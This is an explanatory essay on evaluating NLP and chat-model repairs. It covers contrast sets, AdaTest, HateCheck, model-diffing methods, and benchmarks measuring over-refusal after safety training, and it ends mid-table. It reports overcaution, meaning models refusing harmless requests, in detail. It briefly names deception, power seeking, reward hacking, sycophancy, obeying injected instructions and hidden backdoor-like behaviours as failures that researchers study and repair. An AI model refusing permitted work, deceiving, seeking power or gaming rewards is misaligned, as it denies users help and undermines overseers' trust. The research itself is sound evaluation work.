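A template sentence is usually simpler than real text. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from real test examples instead. An expert makes small edits to an example, usually changing its correct answer, and the resulting group of similar examples is called a contrast set. One original example asks whether a statement supports or opposes school uniforms being worn. The statement says that uniforms emphasize the social divisions they are meant to remove, so it opposes them.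 When "worn" is changed to "banned" in the question, the same statement supports the ban.

Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model answers every example correctly. If a model gets 90% of examples right and its errors are independent, it will be consistent on only 0.9³, or about 73%, of sets with three examples.

Contrast sets are good for finding obstinate errors because the edits usually change the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues also recommend writing them without looking at any model's output. This helps in a before-and-after comparison, because a set built around one model's mistakes would make the other model look better. For many of the datasets they tried, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 examples.

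Both methods find only failures their authors imagined. HANS, for instance, exposed word-overlap shortcuts because its authors already suspected them. Gardner and colleagues say contrast sets have only "negative predictive power": they can show that a model is wrong near a given example, but can't confirm that it is right. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly warn that when commercial sentiment models passed simple fairness tests such as "I am a black woman", this showed only that the models were not unfair enough to fail those tests.

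Later testing of one of these commercial models showed that a test suite can miss failures on simple sentences. The model had failed only 4% of cases on a CheckList test that included clearly positive sentences. People using a different tool then found that it labeled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral.

### AdaTest's testing loop

That tool was AdaTest, from Ribeiro and Lundberg. Its testing loop works as follows:

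1. The user starts a topic, such as negated praise, with a few tests. The model under test may pass all of them.
2. The program puts seven tests from the topic into a prompt for GPT-3, with the worst failures near the end, where they influence the output most.
3. GPT-3 writes new tests in the same style, typically 25 to 150 per prompt. The program runs them on the model under test and sorts them by how badly it fails.
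4. The user reads the top few, discards those with a wrong expectation, and adds the rest to the topic or to a new subtopic. The next prompt draws on these tests.

Repeating the loop moves the tests towards failure even when the starting tests all pass. In one session, the probability that a sentiment model assigned to "positive" rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", and then to 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

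Ten people with a background in language processing tested a sentiment classifier and a text-completion model, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Another 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political opinions that a moderation system would call toxic. With AdaTest, they found about ten times as many per minute as when they wrote every sentence themselves, although they always used AdaTest second and so had some practice by then.

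The second group also showed that it matters who does the testing. Participants wrote some opinions from their own political side's point of view and some from the other side's. Raters then judged whether they might post the opinions written from their side's point of view, and they accepted twice as many when the writer was also on their side. An evaluator checking for harm to a group should therefore include testers from that group.

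The evaluator also runs the original model on each test that the modified model failed. The original will tend to look better on these tests because the search selected them for the modified model's failures. To make the comparison fair, the evaluator runs a separate search on the control model, with the same testers and the same amount of time. For each search, the evaluator then counts the failures on tests that the original model passes. If both counts are about 20, the adversarial examples probably aren't to blame.

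### The debugging loop and its accounting

In AdaTest's debugging loop, the developer fine-tunes the model on the failed tests and then runs the testing loop again. In this second search, Ribeiro and Lundberg discovered that a model repaired on neutral statements about immigration had started calling clearly negative ones neutral. Rerunning the tests in the repair data would have missed this failure, because all those tests expected an answer other than "negative".

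To measure whether repairs cause other damage, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on QQP and on a sentiment task with three labels. They then counted how many CheckList topics each repair "fixed" or "broke":

- A model fails a topic if it gets more than 20% of the cases wrong. The unrepaired QQP model failed 22 of 53 topics, and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.
- A repair fixes a topic if the failure rate falls from above 20% to below it, and breaks a topic if the rate moves the other way.
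- To allow for chance, they trained each repair with three random seeds and drew 5,000 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the predictions with repeats allowed. A change counted only if it was still significant after a correction for false discoveries.

The correction limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold for each that loosens with rank. With 53 topics, the first threshold is 0.05/53, or about 0.001, and the tenth is ten times as high. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then accepts that change and every change with a smaller p-value.

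They compared two sources of repair data for six topics that the model often failed. One was 50 CheckList examples per topic, and the other was the debugging loop, which they started with five examples and continued until failures became hard to find. For QQP, the loop took 2.8 rounds on average and produced about 42 tests per topic. They mixed both kinds of data equally with original training data.

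AdaTest's repairs nearly always fixed the topics they targeted, and some others, without breaking any, while CheckList's repairs often broke other topics. On QQP, training on AdaTest data for all six targeted topics fixed 11 topics and broke none, so at least five of the fixed topics had no training data of their own. The greater variety of AdaTest's sentences may partly explain this. But data from only the first round of AdaTest's loop also tended to break topics, which suggests that repeating the search mattered too.

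The count of broken topics can still leave out some damage. A topic that goes from 1% failures to 19% doesn't count as broken, and neither does one that goes from 30% to 90%, because the model was already failing it. The failure rates would show both. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that other thresholds for counting a topic as broken, such as 10%, didn't change how the methods compared.

### Two repairs with the same validation score

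They then tested the models on data from outside the suite. PAWS contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. An invented example is "Is the train from Leeds to York late?" and "Is the train from York to Leeds late?" These are the accuracies in percent after repairs on all six topics, averaged over five training seeds:

| Test data | Before repair | CheckList repair | AdaTest repair |
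|---|---|---|---|
| QQP validation set | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| PAWS | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment validation set | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| DynaSent, a harder sentiment test | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

On QQP's own validation data, the two repairs differ by 0.1 points, or about 40 answers in 40,000. Each lost nearly a point, so a non-inferiority test would treat them almost identically, and an evaluator with only these scores would have no reason to prefer either. On PAWS, however, they differ by 20.9 points, because one repair made the model much worse at telling similar questions apart and the other made it much better.

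Before the CheckList repair, the model's accuracy on PAWS was already below the 50% expected from random guessing. After the repair, it fell by 11.5 percentage points. At least 11.5% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong, which is about a quarter of those the model had answered correctly.

One topic in the repair data suggests how such damage arises. CheckList labels "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" as duplicates. Testing with AdaTest showed that a model fine-tuned on pairs like these also labeled "more X" and "more [opposite of X]" as duplicates, and did the same for pairs with unrelated words, such as "more British" and "less American". No topic in the CheckList suite tests exactly these pairs, although similar shortcuts did cause failures on topics it contains.

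The amount of repair data doesn't explain the difference. CheckList used slightly more examples per topic than AdaTest, and Ribeiro and Lundberg report similar results with up to 500. They also tried repairing the model with several thousand edited examples made with Polyjuice, a program that generates variations of a sentence. The repaired model scored 37.8 on PAWS, and the repair fixed two topics and broke one.

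"Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models" acknowledges that AdaTest may have introduced bugs that neither the CheckList suite nor the extra datasets caught. The PAWS score rose, but it is an average, so the repaired model may now get some pairs wrong that the original model got right. On the sentiment task, the AdaTest repair lowered the validation score by one point. This loss was not statistically significant, but that doesn't establish that the model kept its performance.

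Similarly, a team building a detector for tasks in emails and meeting notes found that its model missed tasks in the passive voice, such as "the experiment will be run next week". Once the team fixed that, the model flagged "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, and another round of testing and repair corrected the new error. After one person had spent about three hours on this work, the model's F1 on two new datasets was 77.3 and 76.5. The team's earlier repair, which used GPT-3 without repeated testing, had reached 65.6 and 66.0.

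### Withholding kinds of test from the repair

A suitable outside dataset like PAWS won't always exist. An evaluator can imitate one by training the model on some behavioural tests and withholding others.

*Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022) did this with *HateCheck*, a test suite for hate speech detectors. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) chose the suite's 29 kinds of test from earlier research and interviews with people who work against online hate. The tests belong to 11 classes, such as negation and threats, and name seven groups of people. Luz de Araujo and Roth first trained BERT on ordinary tweets, then fine-tuned it on part of the suite.

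Accuracy rose on withheld kinds of test and on withheld groups. It fell slightly on withheld classes of test, such as all those involving negation. The abstract reports this as a decrease, but the p-values were 0.72 and 0.17 for the two tweet datasets, so the evidence supports neither an improvement nor a loss. On ordinary tweets, the F1 score fell significantly.

To find out what had gone wrong, they looked for the tweets whose predicted probabilities had changed most. One was a harmless request for a scholarship, typed with a space between each letter. Fine-tuning cut the model's probability that the tweet was harmless from 98.5% to 1.4%. Every HateCheck example with spaced-out letters is hateful, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate. Finding such errors by sorting ordinary inputs by the change in probability takes little effort, because researchers don't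 need to know in advance what to look for.

In their 2023 study, Luz de Araujo and Roth combine the share of tests passed, s, and the score on ordinary data, o, in a harmonic mean:

G = 2so / (s + o)

G is low if either part is low. One reading model that they fine-tuned only on behavioural tests got 3.8% of ordinary questions exactly right, down from 84.6%, so even with 90% of the tests passed, its G would be only 7.3. The table gives G for models whose fine-tuning data also included ordinary examples:

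| Task | No test data in training | Same kinds of test | New kinds | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Paraphrase | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

An evaluator who used only the kinds of test used in training would report gains of about 20 points on all three tasks. On new kinds of test, the gain is 7.5 points for sentiment and 1.2 for paraphrase, and reading comprehension is worse than before.

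Training a model to fix one failure can also damage a closely related ability. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same with the names swapped, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not. A model trained on only one of these patterns may apply that pattern's label to both, and can then do worse than a model trained on neither. It is therefore especially useful to test on held-out examples that resemble the added training data but have the opposite answer.

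Passing an invariance test can be a bad sign, because a model that always gives the same answer passes all of them. After Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned a sentiment model only on invariance and directional tests, it classified 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, although only 47% were. Some directional tests for sentiment were impossible to fail, because they required that the model's confidence not rise after an edit, and it was often already too high to rise. If adversarial training made a model overconfident, the model would pass more of these tests without having improved.

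### The arithmetic of rare failures

A search that finds nothing doesn't say how often the model fails. For that, the evaluator needs random inputs from actual use. If the model fails on a share p of them, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

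p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 300 random inputs with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million messages a day would have about 1,000 failures a day. If the evaluator sees one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n.

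These bounds assume that the grader, human or machine, recognizes every failure. If the grader notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The inputs must also be independent, which 3,000 messages from 30 users are not.

Random sampling is a poor way to discover an unusual failure. Suppose that one tweet in 10,000 has spaced-out letters and the model misjudges all of them. The evaluator would need about 30,000 random tweets for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error, but a single targeted test would reveal it.

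Finding a failure through a deliberate search shows that it exists, but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. If AdaTest users find 50 failures in an hour, that number depends on their skill and how the program directs the search as much as on the model's quality. To estimate how often one of these failures occurs, the evaluator can define the type of input that triggers it, then count and test those inputs in a random sample of real messages. If 40 of 10,000 messages are of this type and the modified model gets 12 of them wrong, the failure affects about 0.12% of messages, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.21%. Running the original model on the same 40 messages shows how many of the 12 failures are new.

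### Separating real patterns from chance

An evaluator who finds some errors will want to know what they have in common. Many descriptions are possible, and some will seem to fit by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) used a procedure called JANUS to measure how often this happens. JANUS takes a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rates on examples with and without each one. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels among the examples to see how large a difference chance can produce. Properties that stand out are tested again on a second set of examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

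They based the tests on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to three sets of questions. They measured false alarms by shuffling the errors, so that any pattern found had to be false, and measured detection on simulated data of the same size with one real pattern. The standard correction in the table is the false-discovery method that Ribeiro and Lundberg used, here with a 10% limit.

| Question set | Examples | Any false pattern, JANUS | Any false pattern, standard correction | JANUS detects a real 10-point difference | Difference JANUS detects 80% of the time |
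|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document lookups | 160 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

With samples this small, JANUS almost never found a real 10-point difference. On the LongBench setup, it was more likely to report a pattern when none existed than to find the real difference. JANUS missed real differences partly because the second sample must also show a difference of at least 10 points, and a true 10-point difference would fall short of that about half the time. Repantis and colleagues therefore say that finding no pattern on the two public benchmarks doesn't rule out moderate differences.

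JANUS examines a single model. An evaluator could use the same method to compare two models by using negative flips in place of errors, but would need even more examples, since most test sets contain far fewer flips than errors.

### Language models that describe how two models differ

These methods all need someone to choose the properties or topics. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model propose the differences. Their method has four steps:

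1. Group a large collection of prompts by subject, and have both models answer every prompt.
2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give another language model this description and a new answer from the same group, without saying which model wrote it. It scores how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other.
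4. Keep the description only if these scores separate the two models' answers better than chance, after a correction that limits false discoveries to 5%.

To test the method, Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt a persona. They did this for 36 personas, with four runs each, and looked for the difference between the copies using prompts about the other 35. In every run, at least one group of prompts revealed the persona, and on average 65% of the groups did. Most descriptions from the other groups were true but vaguer.

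Detecting a side effect of training is probably harder than detecting a persona, because an instruction to adopt a persona can affect nearly every answer, while a narrow repair may change one in a thousand. The persona runs also don't measure false alarms, because the two copies always differed. The paper reports that the method doesn't find differences when a change has no effect, and the 5% correction is meant to ensure this. An evaluator can check by using the method to compare two runs of the same model, since any difference it reports is a false alarm.

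The number of differences found also depends on the prompts. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, and separately studied knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model. With prompts about personality, the method confirmed 108 of 135 proposed differences for reasoning training and 41 for knowledge editing. With prompts designed to draw out stereotypes, it confirmed fewer for reasoning training than for knowledge editing, at 25 and 37 of 50. A short list of differences may therefore mean that the prompts didn't test what the training changed.

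*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. A language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, and the method then groups similar differences and summarizes each group. Real conversations are a better guide to what users will notice, but a sample of 1,000 will usually miss a failure that affects one conversation in 10,000.

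Other methods look inside the models. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) compares internal features of the two models on general text, without access to the training data. Its best accuracy was 95% at detecting the side effects of removing knowledge about weapons, 85% at detecting a loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning, and only 50% at detecting that training on insecure code had made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The last case is the closest of the three to a failure nobody predicted.

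*AuditBench* (2026) builds models with hidden behaviours to test auditing methods. Its retrained models kept an average of 95.4% of the base model's performance on four instruction-following benchmarks, but comparing the answers showed that they sometimes invented facts they couldn't have known or wandered off topic, and occasionally produced inappropriate content. According to the paper, these checks could still have missed subtler changes.

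A confirmed difference isn't necessarily a failure. If the modified model gives shorter answers, for example, someone still has to decide whether they are worse.

### When to stop searching

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped each repair when finding failures became "qualitatively difficult". This is a practical rule for a developer but weak evidence that few failures remain, because a tired or unimaginative tester will reach that point sooner. An evaluator should set the hours, the number of testers and the language model that suggests tests in advance, and keep them the same when testing the control model.

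Testers can use the failures they have already found to estimate how likely they are to find new kinds. Suppose a search has found 60 failures of 12 kinds, and 3 of those kinds have turned up only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives a probability of about 3/60, or 5%, that the next failure will be of a new kind. If 20 of the 60 failures were each the only one of their kind, the probability would be about 33%, and it would be too early to stop. The estimate assumes that the search continues in the same way. It doesn't cover failures that this kind of search can't find, so changing the tester or topic may be more useful than another hour of the same search.

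The evaluator can also plant known faults in a copy of the model and see whether testers who haven't been told about them find them. If the testers find only five out of ten, they are probably missing many real faults too. Even if they find all ten, they could be missing about a quarter of such faults, by the same arithmetic as for rare failures. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

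After the search ends, evaluators can test a random sample of inputs from actual use to estimate an upper limit on the rate of remaining failures. If one unnoticed failure in 1,000 uses is acceptable, 3,000 inputs with no failures are enough, while a limit of one in 100,000 requires 300,000. Few evaluators can grade that many by hand, so where a rare failure would do serious harm, the developer may need to limit what the model is allowed to do.

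The search has to restart whenever the model changes, but the old tests make a good starting point. Ribeiro and Lundberg took tests they had built against Microsoft's sentiment model and ran them on Google's model, which immediately showed failures in most topics. Google's model passed all the immigration tests, but one more round of suggested tests showed that it labeled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative.

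## Checking chat models trained against harmful prompts

The classifiers in the earlier experiments had to choose a label, but a chat model can also decline to answer, and developers train it to refuse harmful requests. People disguise these requests until the model complies. A disguised request is an adversarial example because a competent person would recognize the harmful request and refuse. In adversarial augmentation, developers pair disguised requests with refusals and train the model on the pairs.

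Both checks also apply to chat models trained against harmful prompts. For these models, retention means that the model still answers ordinary requests as well as it did before this training. The best-known new failure is over-refusal, in which a chat model declines a harmless request. A refusal counts as new only if the original model answered the same request.

### What the training rewards

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the objective of R2D2, an earlier method, as a sum of three terms:

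loss = −log P(refusal | altered harmful request) + log P(harmful answer | altered harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | ordinary request)

Training lowers this loss by making refusals of harmful requests more likely, harmful answers less likely, and helpful answers to ordinary requests more likely. R2D2's developers found they needed the term for helpful answers, because without it a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

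Xhonneux and colleagues' method, CAT, keeps the three terms but shifts the word embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did, instead of searching for altered text. As a result, training with CAT took 299 times less compute than training with R2D2.

Like mixing original examples into a repair, the last term protects only the kinds of harmless request that are in the data. The ordinary data in both methods came from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, while the harmful requests were mostly short commands. A model can partly fit such a mixture by learning to refuse short commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 had overfitted to the grammar of the harmful requests and often refused harmless requests.

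The way developers choose training settings can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes choosing settings on small subsets of MMLU and HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, because full tests required too many resources. This favours settings that produce correct multiple-choice answers and refusals of harmful requests. A setting that also made the model refuse harmless requests would score no worse on either test.

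### The usual retention tests

Developers of chat models mostly check retention with four public benchmarks:

| Test | What the model does | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answers four-option questions in 57 subjects | Share of correct options |
| GSM8K | Solves school arithmetic problems in words | Final number matches the answer |
| IFEval | Follows instructions such as a word limit | A program checks each instruction |
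| MT-Bench | Answers open questions, each with a follow-up | A language model grades the answers from 1 to 10 |

A common way to score MMLU is to compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as the next word, without having it write an answer. Suppose the correct answer is B, and after safety training the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", as in "I can't help with that", 0.06 to B, 0.02 to C, and 0.01 each to A and D. The answer is marked correct because B is the most likely of the four letters, but a user asking the same question would probably get a refusal.

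GSM8K and MT-Bench require a written reply, so a refusal lowers the score. IFEval detects refusals less reliably, because a short refusal can satisfy some instructions, such as a limit of 100 words. But few of the questions in any of these tests sound dangerous, so a model that refuses every question containing the word "kill" would still solve nearly all the arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

The format of the prompt also matters. Chat models learn from conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the model's. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that earlier evaluations used the template when testing harmful requests but left it out when testing general ability. No real service turns the template off for harmless requests. Without it, a model may simply continue the text, so a habit of refusing that it learned in conversation may never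 appear.

To test for this, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". They gave these to the models with the template on and counted the refusals by hand. R2D2 refused some of these requests, and models trained with their own methods refused substantially fewer. Forty requests are enough to expose a severe problem but not a mild one. Even if a model refuses none of them, its true refusal rate on similar requests could be as high as 7%.

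### Tests for over-refusal

XSTest is one of two benchmarks that target the requests a safety-trained model is most likely to misjudge. It pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones of similar structure, much like a contrast set. In an invented example, a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program in one prompt and how to kill a neighbour in the other. A model that reacts to the word "kill" will treat both the same way. The evaluator has to score both halves, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless half.

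OR-Bench is a larger set of harmless prompts that look unsafe. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B refused to help a user with a website for debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech.

Over-refusal can also depend on whom a prompt mentions. On ToxiGen, a dataset about demographic groups, Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to answer a message that only expressed pride in being Jewish. As with toxicity filters, an evaluator needs to measure the refusal rate for each group.

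One over-refusal test is not enough. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-7B on 500 requests with suitable replies: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 harmless but risky-sounding. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered rose from 69.8% to 80.9%, but the share it answered on the hard subset of OR-Bench fell from 62.3% to 58.1%. Chance may account for part of that fall, but an evaluator who had run only XSTest would have seen only a clear improvement.

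### Circuit breakers and a level MMLU score

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, measured general ability and over-refusal on the same models. One method they tested, circuit-breaker training, changes how a model represents harmful material internally. It has the same purpose and possible side effects as adversarial augmentation, though it isn't strictly a form of it, because it doesn't have to search for inputs that fool the model.

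The training compares the internal signals of the new model with those of a frozen copy of the original. In simplified form, it uses two penalties:

erase = max(0, cos(old signal, new signal)), on harmful material

retain = ‖old signal − new signal‖, on harmless conversations and existing refusals

The cosine measures how closely two signals point in the same direction. It is 1 at the start of training, when the two models are identical, and 0 when the new signal is at right angles to the old one. The erase penalty pushes the model's handling of harmful material away from what it was, while the retain penalty keeps its handling of everything else the same.

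The table gives results in percent for two models. The RB method adds further constraints to circuit breakers. The attack column gives the average success rate of disguised harmful requests, and the last column gives average over-refusal across three tests, including the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Model | Training | MMLU | GSM8K | Attack success | OR-Bench refusals | Average over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
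| Mistral-7B | Original | 59.06 | 42.61 | 46.06 | 14.52 | 13.51 |
| | Circuit breakers | 59.02 | 42.23 | 9.25 | 52.43 | 37.49 |
| | RB | 58.99 | 41.55 | 3.95 | 93.98 | 81.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 63.81 | 75.82 | 13.71 | 65.20 | 40.31 |
| | Circuit breakers | 63.75 | 75.66 | 7.49 | 74.21 | 45.21 |
| | RB | 63.69 | 75.06 | 5.46 | 97.38 | 75.96 |

Circuit breakers lowered Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 0.04 points, or about six of the 14,042 questions. Even if a tenth of its answers had changed between right and wrong, the model would pass a non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin. But its refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 14.5% to 52.4%, so it refused at least 44% of the prompts that the original model answered. The average over-refusal rate varied by about half a point between runs, so chance can't explain the rise.

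RB, the more extreme case, made Mistral-7B refuse 94% of the OR-Bench prompts but changed its MMLU score by only 0.07 points. GSM8K requires written solutions, but the score on it fell by only about a point, presumably because arithmetic problems don't resemble harmful requests. A developer who relied on these two scores would conclude that the training had done almost no harm.

MMLU scores also don't reflect improvements in over-refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues developed a fine-tuning method that keeps the training signal from harmless prompts apart from the signal for refusals. It raised the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that Llama-2-7B answered from 26% to 77%, while the model's MMLU score barely changed, from 46.81 to 46.82.

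OR-Bench uses prompts chosen because models tend to misjudge them, so its results don't mean that Mistral-7B with circuit breakers refuses half of what people ask. If one ordinary request in 100 resembles these prompts, the circuit-breaker training adds refusals on about 0.4% of ordinary requests.

The effect also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same training raised average over-refusal only from 15.1% to 15.6%, but it also lowered attack success only from 18.1% to 16.9%. The training seems to have had little effect on this model, so the small rise in over-refusal doesn't count in its favor.

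#### Why harmless prompts are affected

Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal signals. The classifiers did this well, but when tested on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, they labeled most of them harmful. If a model represents these harmless prompts and harmful ones similarly, training that changes its response to one kind is likely to change its response to the other.

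Their remedy gives less weight in training to harmful examples that resemble commonly refused harmless ones. It also trains the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun, so that it has more context than the prompt alone. For Mistral-7B, average over-refusal fell to 21.0%, with attack success at 12.2%. Llama-3-8B ended with less over-refusal than the original model (25.4% against 40.3%), and attack success still fell from 13.7% to 8.6%.

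Part of this gain may be specific to the OR-Bench test. The method uses 1,000 OR-Bench prompts to determine which harmful examples get less weight, and Llama improved most on that test, with refusals falling by 26 points. Refusals also fell by 20 points on a separate test, FalseReject, so the improvement isn't limited to OR-Bench. On the third test, PHTest, refusals rose by one point.

### An audit of 21 models

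If refusing more were simply the price of safety, a developer might accept it. Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open models on both kinds of error. On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and it was almost uncorrelated with harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). These are five of the models:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
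|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata-7B refused two in five harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both kinds of prompt. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

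The correlation is based on only 21 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so there could be a moderate relationship in either direction. It also compares models from developers who used different data and methods, so it doesn't predict what happens when one developer trains one model to refuse more. Zhang and colleagues found a clear trade-off in that situation. Seven published defences either lowered the success rate of attacks on Mistral-7B or left it roughly unchanged, and every one that lowered it by more than a couple of points at least doubled average over-refusal.

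Refusal rates from different papers are hard to compare. The audit reports an over-refusal rate of 11% for Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench, while Zhang and colleagues report 65% for the same model. Most of the gap probably comes from Zhang and colleagues' use of the hard subset. They also used a different judge, the program that decides what counts as a refusal, although Hasan and Biswas found that two such judges agreed well on over-refusal and much less well on harmful compliance. A comparison of the original and modified models therefore needs to use the same prompts, template and judge for both.

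### Ten repairs by automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied both checks on a much larger scale. They had AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that repair ten failures in a smaller model. Some of these failures are unrelated to harmful requests, but the checks were the same for all ten.

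| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model repaired | What the held-out test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B | Questions with false assumptions, over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | A kind of disguise not used in the search |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | Qwen3.5-2B | Tasks that use software tools |
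| Power seeking | Acts harmfully or covertly to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | New text-adventure games |
| Deception | Contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | New situations that reward deception |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
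| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Phi-4-mini | Cases under EU data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success and ignores the real goal | Qwen3.5-2B | Text-adventure choices between reward and ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | Science questions |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier results, write a training program, run it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and receive scores on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores it was trying to raise. It never saw the test questions and was not allowed to train on answers written by a stronger model.

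For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.50 to 0.80 closes 60% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when the shares are uneven. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.50 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If one benchmark doesn't improve, the geometric mean is zero.

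The best method closed 82% of the gap for deception but only about 26% for sycophancy. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The held-out benchmarks are a fairer test because the agents never optimized for them, and the leading method scored better than the untrained model on all ten. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

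The last test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario, talks to the model under test, and tries to draw out the failure. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). On three-turn audits, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, and the score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7. Petri uses new scenarios, and the researchers did not use Petri scores to choose methods in these runs, so these results are their most independent evidence that the repairs extend beyond the benchmarks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so any blind spot it had would affect both roles.

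#### Repairs made against a single benchmark

In another test, the agents had only one benchmark to improve. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others, so it made the model worse on one of them. Jia and Liang's retrained model had the same trouble generalizing when they moved the distractor.

For jailbreaks, three teams each worked against one set of harmful requests. All improved on their own set, but the average change on sets they hadn't worked on was close to zero. The easiest way to improve was to refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, but the check required at least 58%. Without that check, the search would have favoured models that refuse nearly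 everything.

### The capability gate

Every repaired model also had to pass a check on general ability, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner call the capability gate. It used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval. A model failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on one of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval.

This rule tolerates large losses. Suppose that the original model gets 120 of the 200 GSM8K questions right, or 60%. Its interval is about 53.2% to 66.8%. A repaired model with 93 correct answers scores 46.5%, and its interval reaches up to 53.4%. The two intervals just overlap, so the model passes after losing 13.5 points. The table shows the largest drop from 60% that would pass at three sample sizes:

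| Questions | Half-width of the original's interval | Largest drop that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.8 points | About 13.5 points |
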